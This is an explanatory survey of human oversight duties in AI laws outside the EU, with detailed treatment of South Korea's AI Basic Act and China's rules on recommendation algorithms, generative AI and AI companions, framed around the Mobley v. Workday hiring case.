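# Human oversight and control requirements in AI laws outside the European Union

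## What a legal duty of human oversight consists of

Human oversight, in law, means any arrangement that gives a person the task and the power to monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system or its decisions. The European Union's version is the best known, but lawmakers and regulators elsewhere, including in South Korea and Colorado, have written their own, and these differ more than the shared term suggests. Some require a company to supervise its systems whether or not anyone complains. Others reserve a particular decision for a doctor, or let someone who lost a job or a loan ask for a review. Many are only advisory.

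Derek Mobley says he applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening software from Workday, a human resources software company, and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out his allegations, which remain unproven, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Mobley infers from the hour and speed of the Unum rejection that software alone rejected him. His complaint also cites Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates.

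Workday disputes this. A spokesperson told the trade publication HR Dive that customers keep full control of their hiring and that the tools have "human oversight at their core". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company argued in November 2026 filings that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The company also said that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions in March 2027. Applicants have no good way of telling whether a person reviewed their application.

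The statutes Mobley relies on forbid discrimination but do not require human review. A legislature that wanted to require it would have to choose where in the process it should happen. Someone could test the software on past applications before any employer uses it, read each application before the rejection goes out, monitor rejection rates each month, or reopen Mobley's file when he objects. A recruiter reading each application might notice that the software had misread Mobley's résumé, but would probably never notice that it rejected older applicants more often, since that pattern shows up only across thousands of files. Someone monitoring the rates might notice the pattern but would probably miss the misread résumé.

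### Five questions about any oversight duty

A law that requires human oversight may specify or leave open five things: who must act, when they must act, what power they have, what triggers the duty, and who can enforce it.

In Mobley's case, the duty to act could fall on the developer, which builds the system (Workday), or the deployer, which uses it in its own decisions (Unum). Workday argued in 2024 that it only supplied a tool that applied the employers' criteria, but Lin let the case proceed. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she held that the complaint adequately alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

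A law that defines these roles too narrowly can leave nobody responsible for oversight. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the Korean lawyer Kang Ji-won raised this concern about South Korea's AI Basic Act, which puts its duties on businesses that provide AI. A bank that builds its own loan-screening model and never offers it to anyone could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer nor a deployer. Kang did not predict that this argument would succeed, and asked only that the law rule it out. Someone inside the organisation must also do the overseeing, and this might be any employee, or someone with training or a professional licence. According to the law firm Baker Botts, South Korea's decree requires the company to name a responsible manager and give contact details.

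The timing of human oversight matters because early and late checks catch different things. The EU AI Act's rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. For remote biometric identification, it also requires a check just before the decision. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. Checks after the event are less burdensome but can come too late. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, applied this to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. 김 reported Jeong as saying that if a person looks only once the agent has finished, the harm may already have happened, but if a person has to approve every step, there is little reason to use an agent.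 Jeong would sort tasks in advance into those that need approval before the agent acts and those it can handle alone. A job rejection falls somewhere in between, because a reviewer can reverse it, but doing so is worth little once the employer has filled the post.

Article 14 gives a fairly full list of an overseer's powers, which range from monitoring a system to stopping it. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any given case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. A recruiter who can override Mobley's rejection can help Mobley, but one who can switch off the screening can also help later applicants. People do not always use the powers they have, and Article 14 also requires that overseers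 stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong.

Laws also differ in what triggers the duty. Many attach their heavier duties to a class of high-impact or high-risk AI, which each defines differently. South Korea's list includes the assessment of schoolchildren, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the statute. Other laws apply according to how much of the decision the machine made. If a duty covers only decisions that software makes entirely alone, an employer can escape it by having a recruiter click "reject" on the basis of the software's ranking. Lawmakers can address this by requiring meaningful human involvement, in which a person understands the output, weighs it and has authority to depart from it, or by lowering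 the threshold for the machine's part. Colorado lowered its threshold in 2026. Its new law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, whereas the 2024 act it replaced required a "substantial factor", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. Someone must still work out how far a score influenced a recruiter, a difficulty Kang also raised about the Korean law.

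A duty can also apply only after an event, such as an adverse decision (one that denies a person something or leaves them worse off) or a request from the person affected. This kind of duty depends on the person knowing that software was involved, which Mobley had to guess from a timestamp.

Mobley brought his own suit, but an applicant could not do so under Colorado's new law. The state attorney general enforces the law and, according to Goodwin, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. In South Korea, the science ministry can order a company to suspend a dangerous service. The law firm Cooley lists fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Failing to appoint a human supervisor is not on that list, so a company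 would presumably be fined for this only after ignoring an order to appoint one.

### Four forms of duty

Certain answers to these questions tend to go together, and most oversight rules take one of four forms.

Operator control is a duty of the organisation that builds or runs the system, whether or not anyone complains. For example, according to Cooley, South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact AI, including hiring systems, to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision.

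A reserved decision is one that only a human, or only a human with a stated qualification, may legally make. In February 2026, Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution that leaves the physician with final authority over diagnoses, treatments and prognoses, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

Review on request depends on a contest right, which lets a person affected by a decision challenge it and have it reconsidered. From January 2027, an employer in Colorado whose software materially influenced the rejection of a job applicant will have to tell the applicant what part the software played and what rights the applicant now has. Legislatures differ on whether a human must do the review.

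Soft law consists of official principles and recommendations that carry no penalty of their own. One example is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may follow although it is not mandatory. Companies therefore have some reason to take such a document seriously, even if nobody can fine them under it.

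These forms of oversight would have affected Mobley very differently. Under operator control, Workday or Unum would have needed someone supervising the system before he applied. If the law reserved rejections for people, the 1:50 a.m. rejection could not have gone out unless a recruiter had made the decision at that hour. A right to contest would have helped him only once he objected, and he would have needed to know there was something to object to. Guidance might have led Unum to do any of this voluntarily, but Mobley could not have relied on it. A single law can combine forms, as Article 14 does when it adds the two-person check on biometric matches to a general design duty.

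### Ranks of legal instrument

The same sentence about human oversight can bind a whole economy or nobody, depending on the kind of document that contains it.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope. A ministry or agency issues regulations or decrees under a power the statute gave it. These are also binding, and they often contain most of the practical detail. The Korean statute has little more than a line on human oversight, which Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) renders as ensuring "human management and supervision of high-impact AI". The decree and the ministry's guidelines turn that line into tasks. According to Baker Botts, these include deciding when and how people can intervene, installing ways to interrupt the system and roll back what it did, and training staff in its limits. Professional regulators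 can also make binding rules for their own field, as the Brazilian medical council did.

A directive here means an order from a government to its own departments. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the leading example. It can require a federal department to involve a person in a decision about benefits, but it does not apply to a private employer such as Unum.

Guidance is harder to recognise, because officials often word it as commands. The 2025 edition of China's framework calls for a human control system at critical stages "to ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under the Chinese cyberspace regulator's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, users should keep the final decision (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). A country can also issue guidance alongside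 a binding statute. South Korea announced national AI ethics principles in August 2026, seven months after its AI Basic Act took effect. Experts told Lee (*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, 2026) that the principles have no legal force.

A bill is only a proposal. Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2,338/2023, a general AI law, without a dissenting vote in December 2024, but in August 2026, according to TozziniFreire, the bill was still waiting in the Chamber of Deputies with no date for a vote. Korea already has a statute, and its legislators are proposing changes. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one of nine bills introduced there in the summer of 2026, which would extend the high-impact class from hiring to the assignment and management of existing workers.

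Some of these laws are not yet in effect or not yet fully enforced. Colorado's governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026, but most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. South Korea's statute has applied since January 22, 2026, but the ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration.

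### The European reference points and the position elsewhere

Legislators outside the EU mostly copy, adapt or reject two European provisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the model for operator control, and it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives its starting dates as December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for the other. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects individuals by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

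| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Form of duty | Status in December 2026, or at the date given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Operator control | In force; ministry generally defers fines |
| China | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Review on request | In force |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Advisory |
| Colorado (US) | SB26-189 | Review on request | Signed; mostly effective January 1, 2027 |
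| California (US) | SB 1120, on health insurers' decisions | Reserved decision | In force |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Operator control; reserved decision at the higher impact levels | In force, for federal departments only |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Operator control | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Review on request | In force |
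| Brazil | General Data Protection Law (2018) | Review on request | In force |
| Brazil | Bill 2,338/2023 | Operator control and review on request | Pending in August 2026 |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation | Operator control | In force |
| Chile, Colombia | General AI bills | Operator control | Not yet law at the end of 2025 |
| Australia | Proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Operator control | Dropped in December 2025 |
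| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | Guidance | Advisory |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Guidance | Advisory |

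## A standing duty on companies to supervise high-impact AI: South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and amended it twice before it took effect in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English listing (2026). The Act states the duty to supervise high-impact AI in a single line. A company also has to read a decree, a ministerial notice and two guidelines to find out whether the duty applies to it and what it would then have to do.

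### Which systems count as high-impact

A system is high-impact only if it meets two tests. The first is whether a company uses it in a listed area. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline for operators of high-impact AI, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists ten: energy supply, drinking water production, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests, hiring and loan screening, transport, public bodies' decisions about public services, and the assessment of children from nursery to secondary school. The second test is whether the system may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, or put them at risk. Software that schedules job interviews belongs to a listed area but would probably fail the second test, because a badly timed interview rarely prevents anyone from getting a job.

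The ministry explains how to judge significance in a separate guideline, which Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) summarises as it stood in October 2025. A company should weigh how essential the right at stake is and how much the AI increases the risk to it. It can use numerical indicators but should not rely on them entirely. It should also consider the system's positive effects and social acceptability, which seems to let a company argue that a useful and widely accepted system falls outside the high-impact class.

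Each company decides for itself whether its AI systems are high-impact. If it cannot decide, it may ask the ministry to confirm the answer under Article 33. A company that already considers its system high-impact can start complying without asking, and a company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact does not have to tell anyone.

Companies have found the tests hard to apply. The ministry opened a support desk on the day the Act took effect, and Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports 552 consultations in about ten weeks, 290 of them online. The online total had reached 461 by September 2026, according to 조 (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, so online enquiries had slowed. Of those 461, 117 were about whether a system was high-impact, second only to the 212 about transparency duties such as labelling AI output. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang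 University, argues that people with different perspectives will disagree about what a "significant impact" is, and wants the criteria in the statute or a binding decree so that companies can predict the answer.

It is also unclear whether hiring software counts as high-impact when a recruiter reads its score and then makes the final choice. Neither test mentions who decides. The Act's definition of an AI system covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so producing a score could be enough. The ministry issued its guideline on these judgements on January 22 and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*, but the revision does not seem to have settled the point. In November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won was still asking for clearer criteria for such cases, as 김 reported. *How to Screen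 for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a guide for companies, recommends recording how staff use the output in real decisions.

If a human final decision always took a system out of the high-impact class, a company could escape the supervision duty by having a recruiter click to approve the system's output. But if a human final decision never mattered, a company would owe the full set of duties for a score that its staff barely looked at.

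### What the Act and the Decree require

Article 34(1) gives operators of high-impact AI six things to do:

1. Plan for risks and manage them.
2. Prepare to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and the training data in outline.
3. Protect users.
4. Have people manage and supervise the system.
5. Keep documents showing what the company did.
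6. Do anything else that the presidential AI council decides on.

Article 27 of the Enforcement Decree requires the company to post the supervisor's name and contact details at its premises or on its website. The company must also publish the outlines of its plans under items 1 to 3, leaving out trade secrets, and keep records of all its measures for five years. Under this rule, someone in Derek Mobley's position could have found a person to write to, but Article 27 does not require that person to reply or to reopen an application.

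The Decree also spares deployers from repeating some of developers' work. If a developer has already carried out items 1 to 3, a deployer that takes over the system counts as having done the same, unless the deployer significantly changes what the system does or is for. This relief does not cover item 4, human supervision. An employer that counts as a deployer could therefore rely on the software vendor's risk plan, but it would need its own supervisor and would have to name that person on its website.

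The vendor's staff can see how the model behaves across many clients, but they usually have no authority to reverse a client's rejection of an applicant. The employer's supervisor can have that authority, but may know little about how the model works. Under the Decree, a deployer can ask the developer for the materials it needs, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. If the scores suddenly shifted and the vendor was slow to explain why, the employer's supervisor could stop using the software but would struggle to correct it.

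A deployer that changes a system enough becomes a developer and loses the relief. The ministry's example is a company that builds a general-purpose AI model into its own high-impact system. An employer that turned a general chatbot model into a résumé screener would probably count as a developer and have to do items 1 to 3 itself.

A second exemption does cover human supervision, along with every other item in Article 34(1). Under Article 34(3), a company that has already taken equivalent measures under certain other laws, listed in an annex to the Decree, counts as having met Article 34(1).

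### From one line to a list of tasks

The ministry sets out a supervisor's day-to-day duties in a notice, since neither the Act nor Article 27 describes them. Article 7 of the notice adds regular checks for errors and falling performance to the intervention rules, stop functions and training mentioned earlier.

The notice is worded as a set of obligations, but the Act only empowers the minister to recommend that companies follow it. The operator guideline, which expands on the notice, has no legal force, as the ministry acknowledges in the guideline's opening pages. The supervision duty therefore legally requires companies to have someone supervise the AI, let the public find out who that is, and keep records, but almost everything more specific is advice.

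That advice is fairly undemanding about monitoring. The Ministry of Science and ICT does not expect companies to monitor AI round the clock, and lets them choose between intervening constantly and only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk. It describes three arrangements, taken from an international standard and a World Economic Forum guide. In the first, a person makes the decision with the AI's help, as in medical diagnosis. In the second, the AI decides while a person monitors it and can step in, as in navigation. In the third, the AI decides with nobody involved, as when an airline's software predicts which spare parts it will need. The ministry does not specify which arrangement a hiring or lending system needs.

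The guidance on powers is more concrete. Developers should design systems so that people can notice abnormal results and intervene, for example by having the software raise an alert when it crosses a set threshold. Deployers should have the authority and tools to pause or modify the system, and the ministry's checklist adds restarting it and disabling particular functions. Deployers should also have logs to work out what went wrong. The guideline is softer than the notice on emergency stops, presenting them as something a company may consider.

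A company that uses an open-source model may be unable to base its alerts on the model's internal confidence. The ministry suggests that such companies watch for abnormal outputs instead and have people check and correct results.

Companies can appoint an existing employee, who may have other duties, rather than hire a specialist. The ministry considers it more important to define clearly when that person can step in and with what authority. Developers should train deployers on typical faults, including data bias and system outages, and deployers should tell users about the system's limits.

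This training may not be enough, because a part-time supervisor could have every power on the ministry's list and still approve whatever the software produced. The ministry drew on Article 14 of the EU AI Act for the guideline and cites its passages on understanding a system's limits and on stopping the system, but not the one on automation bias. The ministry's own advice on supervision doesn't mention the problem either.

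In most of the ministry's examples, a person reviews only some cases. One is a British health service agency that extracts text from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month, and sends a document to a person only if the software's confidence score falls below a set level. In a sample form for operators, the ministry suggests having a person approve any financial transaction of 1 billion won or more before it goes through. Selective review takes less staff time than checking everything, but it misses errors that don't trigger an alert, such as wrong results that the software scores with high confidence.

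### A hiring system that follows the guideline

The ministry's example of a hypothetical hiring product, AI-Career, shows how little human involvement might satisfy the ministry. AI-Career reads résumés, runs video interviews and makes the final hiring decision automatically. It analyses applicants' faces, gaze and posture, transcribes what they say and evaluates their answers. Its makers trained the video and speech models on 20,000 interview recordings, and 65% of the data came from men.

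Three situations call for human intervention:

| What triggers it | Example | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software's confidence is below the threshold | 0.62, when the threshold is 0.80 | The result appears with a "low reliability" notice and the score |
| The software cannot find a passage that supports its result | It fails to highlight any sentence | The result appears without one, and the operator sees an error message |
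| Results for different groups diverge too far | The rate of recommended hires differs too much by sex or age | The company reviews all results for the affected group, then checks and adjusts the model |

The third case is the only one in which anyone has to reconsider decisions. In the other two, staff see a warning, but the example includes no instructions for what they should do about it. None of the three responses stops the system. Elsewhere, the example lists an "automatic stop" for results that repeatedly exceed a bias threshold, but the measure it describes is a notification to request a review. The company can also withhold results when a recording is poor, and roll back a faulty update.

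A rejection like Mobley's could therefore still go out at 1:50 in the morning, as long as the software reported high confidence and could cite a sentence in his answers. The group comparison might help him more, because AI-Career's staff check every month for differences by sex, age and race. They might find the kind of pattern he alleges, though perhaps only after many people had lost the chance of a job.

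The example is also inconsistent. According to its overview, the software decides by itself who passes and who fails, but its user guide forbids clients to reject anyone on the software's output alone. A client following the guide would need a person to consider every rejection, and the table of interventions does not include this step. The ministry still ticked "yes" for every item on the checklist, so a company could copy these arrangements and reasonably believe it had done enough.

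The ministry's sample form includes a stricter model for loans. When a decision could seriously affect a customer, such as approving or refusing a loan, the system pauses and passes the case to a senior reviewer, and the decision becomes final only once a human expert approves it. The ministry does not explain why this safeguard should apply to loan applicants but not job applicants.

AI-Career's applicants can object, and the company then guarantees a review by a human expert. This review falls under the user-protection duty in item 3, so a deployer can rely on the developer's arrangements for it. The guideline's general suggestion is less generous to people who object, since a company could either have an expert review the decision or explain the AI's reasons from its logs.

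### Who has to appoint the supervisor

The Act counts a company as a deployer only if it uses a developer's AI to offer an AI product or service. This is partly why a lender with its own in-house model might fall outside the Act, as Kang warned. Kang added that, as a result, such a lender might not have to tell applicants that AI screened them.

An employer that buys its software could similarly claim to be only a user of the vendor's service. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) explains that someone who merely uses AI output to make their own content is a user, not an operator, and gives the example of a person who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. An employer that reads a score before rejecting an applicant is not obviously different, although the applicant, rather than the employer, bears the consequences.

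The ministry's guideline does not settle the matter. Its AI-Career example treats the client companies as deployers. But in the pages on training, a case study of Genesis Lab, a real company that makes software for video interviews, describes both the applicants and the clients' HR managers as users.

If employers are deployers, each one needs its own supervisor, because the Decree's relief does not cover item 4. If they are users, the Act may require only the vendor's supervisor, who probably cannot overturn an employer's decision. The law would then require someone to supervise the software but not the hiring decisions. Kang's argument about in-house systems has a worse result, because nobody would have to supervise them at all. That reading would be hard to reconcile with a statute that lists hiring and loan screening among its high-impact uses.

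### Fines and proposed changes

Companies have faced little risk of being fined in the Act's first year. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft Decree in late 2025, it promised to help companies comply during the grace period for fines (*Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). That period is at least a year long, so counting from the day the Act took effect, it cannot end before January 22, 2027. Even then, the ministry would probably have to order a company to appoint a supervisor before fining it. The order would presumably have to be based on the Act and the Decree, because the detailed tasks are only recommendations.

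The rules may change before anyone tests them, because a study group is reviewing the Act. The software industry association BSA has objected to new binding rules under Article 32, a separate article on AI safety, during the review. It fears that companies will set up procedures that they soon have to replace.

The bill on assigning and managing workers, one of nine amendment bills from the summer of 2026, would partly address Kang's complaint that companies cannot tell whether the law covers personnel decisions other than hiring. It would not address Kang's other examples, AI that sets insurance premiums and AI that trades shares automatically. Kang did not propose adding all of these uses to the high-impact class. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but are not high-impact.

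Another of the nine, from Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues, concerns AI agents, as 안 reported. It would require operators to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Jeong Jun-hwa's proposal would also single out tasks that need a person's approval first. For example, an agent with authority to transfer money might still need someone to confirm each large payment. Jeong also wants operators to keep records that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did and which company was responsible for each part. But Jeong is wary of legislating too quickly, and thinks the government should assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before lawmakers adopt it.

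## Manual intervention, user choice and controllability: China

China's regulators have regulated one kind of service at a time, beginning with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and reaching AI companions in 2026, whereas South Korea put its supervision duty into one statute for all high-impact AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of these rules and issues them jointly with other ministries. The rules are based on a few statutes, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) explain in their survey *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

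Users, the company that runs an AI system and the state can each have control over it. Users have control when they can switch the system off, stop using it or challenge what it did. The company has control when its staff can check the output and correct the system. The state has control when officials decide what the system must show or suppress, inspect it, or order the company to stop. A single case can involve all three, as when a company moderator deletes a video under the state's standard and the user who posted it appeals.

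### Recommendation feeds

The algorithm recommendation provisions took effect on March 1, 2022. They cover software that ranks, filters, personalises or generates online information, and software that assigns work, such as delivery orders.

Article 11 comes closest to a human oversight duty. It requires platforms to set up "mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice" (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). The same sentence requires them to promote information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on home screens, trending searches, charts and pop-up windows. The platform's own employees therefore carry out the intervention. Its stated aim is to promote approved content, and the article does not mention catching the algorithm's mistakes.

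Article 14 limits what that employee may do by barring platforms from manipulating charts, search rankings or trending topics to influence public opinion or evade supervision. An editor might have to promote a positive story to the trending list, but could break the rules by demoting a story that embarrassed the company. Both are manual interventions, and whether one is required or prohibited depends on the state's view of what the public should see.

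Article 17 gives users more direct control. A platform must offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. The platform chooses which to offer, so users may not be able to turn recommendation off entirely. If a user does turn it off, the platform must stop immediately. Users can also choose or delete the tags that the platform uses to profile them. Article 11 concerns what everyone sees on prominent pages, so a user who opts out of personalisation would presumably still see the promoted content.

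Even so, this right was unusual at the time. A 2022 Chinese commentary, *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, called it a world first and noted that the EU's comparable proposal, in the Digital Markets Act, was not yet law. The commentary discusses the "information cocoon", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for the narrow world of people who only receive information they already like. Turning off personalisation is a plausible remedy, at least for users who look for the setting.

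Article 22 also requires platforms to provide a channel for appeals and complaints. They must explain their procedure, give a time limit for replying, and report the result. They do not have to use a human reviewer, and they set the time limit themselves. The later rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and AI companions contain almost the same duty, with the same gaps.

The provisions set a clearer penalty for denying users choice than for breaching the content control rules in Article 11. Under the official Chinese text, a platform that denies users the Article 17 options or an appeal channel first gets a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 11 has no fine of its own, and officials deal with breaches under other laws and rules, which could be harsher.

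The state exercises its own control mainly through registration. A platform "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" must file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launching, and must undergo a security assessment. These duties apply when a platform's system could affect what large numbers of people think or do, whereas South Korea's apply when a system could seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights.

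### Reviewing and stopping generated content

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for generating or editing text, voices, images, video and virtual scenes with AI, and it includes deepfakes. The rules on it have applied since January 10, 2023. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the system's results by "technical measures or manual methods", according to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Because of the "or", a provider can comply by using an automatic filter without a human reviewer.

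The review is also mostly a check on users. Providers must verify users' real identities and maintain a library of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content. When they find such content, they must deal with it, keep records, report it to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to account closure. Article 15 comes closer to supervising the technology, since it requires providers and their technical suppliers to review their algorithms periodically, but it doesn't specify what they should look for or who should conduct the reviews.

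The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, go further by requiring providers to correct the model. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, then correct the model, for example through further training, and report to the authorities. If a chatbot praised a banned separatist group, its operator would have to block the answer, change the model so that it stopped giving such answers, and tell the regulator.

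The same steps could protect individuals. Article 4 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) prohibits content that incites subversion, but also requires providers to prevent discrimination and to respect people's reputation, privacy and health. Someone defamed by a chatbot could complain to the company under Article 15 or to the authorities under Article 18, and the company might then have to retrain the model. The rules are weaker for answers that are wrong but not illegal. Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy, but a chatbot that misstated a tax deadline would probably not trigger Article 14.

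Most of the detailed checking seems to concern political and other illegal content. The measures themselves contained no tests for companies to run, but TC260, the CAC's technical standards group, supplied them a few months later. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the TC260 document as setting out exactly how to check training data and outputs for illegal content. A company that followed it would do a lot of human and automated checking, but would not necessarily check whether the model treated a particular person fairly.

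The measures also leave out much of what oversight laws elsewhere cover. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 excludes companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An employer that used a model in-house to rank job applicants would probably not be covered.

### Refusing an automated decision

That employer would instead have to consider Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. The article covers software that analyses personal information to assess characteristics such as a person's habits, finances, health or credit and then makes a decision. Such decisions must be transparent and fair, and companies may not use them to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. When an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation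 and can refuse to let the company decide solely by automated means.

This is the clearest control individuals have under any of the Chinese rules, and it applies whether or not the system could sway public opinion. The law covers state bodies as well as companies, so in principle someone could also use it against an automated decision by a government office.

Article 24 has limits similar to those of the GDPR's Article 22. An applicant in Derek Mobley's position would still have to find out that software was involved, and an employer could still avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve the rejection, since the article does not define how much the recruiter has to do. Article 24 is also less specific than the GDPR about what happens after a person refuses an automated decision. The right to refuse suggests that a human must make the decision instead, but the article does not specify a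 new review or a deadline for one.

On paper, the Personal Information Protection Law has stronger enforcement than the algorithm provisions. A company that rejects a request under the law must give reasons, and the person who made the request can sue. For serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover for the previous year. A company must also assess the effects on individuals before it uses personal information for automated decisions, which gives its staff a chance to find problems before anyone complains.

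Article 20 of the 2022 algorithm provisions also requires platforms to protect the pay and rest of delivery drivers and others who get their work from an app, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate earnings and impose penalties. But no one has to look at an order before the app assigns it. A driver penalised by the app for a late delivery could use the platform's appeal channel, and might invoke Article 24 if the penalty was serious enough, but both depend on the driver objecting.

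### The human takeover that regulators dropped

In December 2025 the CAC proposed much more demanding rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with users emotionally. Article 11 of the draft, which Huanqiu (2025) published in full, required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, and required the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers also had to report on these takeovers in their safety assessments.

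A chatbot that has agreed with a user for months might keep agreeing in a crisis, whereas a trained person could recognise the danger and intervene. But Singer and Sheehan report an objection from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed to be private could make things worse. They also called the requirement logistically complicated. The draft's definition covered nearly every public chatbot, and Doubao, the largest in China, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If one in 10,000 of them mentioned suicide in a given month, the company would have had to staff about 34,500 takeovers, many of them probably at night.

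The CAC and four other departments issued the final measures on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. They do not contain the takeover requirement. Instead, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 13 requires the system to promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help if the user shows extreme emotional swings. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening state, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with help and other necessary measures and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

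A provider could still bring a person into the conversation, but it could also rely on software for everything up to the message to the user's mother. The measures do not require anyone to check first whether the user meant what they typed. OpenAI's practice in the United States is somewhat different. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that, in cases of acute distress, OpenAI says its systems and trained reviewers may trigger a notification to a linked parent or guardian. Having a reviewer decide whether to send the notification would avoid the problem Daum describes, of a stranger suddenly joining the conversation, and would reduce the risk that a song lyric or a bad joke leads to an alarming phone call.

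The regulators changed several other provisions that affect who has control:

| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User states an intention to self-harm | A person takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emergency contacts | Minors and older people supply them at registration | Providers ask users generally for a guardian or emergency contact |
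| Right to leave a conversation at once | Emotional companionship services only | All services under the measures |
| Using conversations to train models | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Serious safety risk | Provider restricts or stops service, keeps records and reports to the authorities | Provider restricts or stops service and keeps records |
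| Fines in the measures themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

These changes favour different parties. Users gained a wider right to leave. Under Article 19, the service must stop promptly when they ask by button, voice or keyword, and it must not keep them talking. Companies gained easier access to training data, which Singer and Sheehan had thought likely because almost all companies train on users' conversations. The state no longer receives one automatic report, but it can now impose fines. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the highest fines, from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000), apply where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

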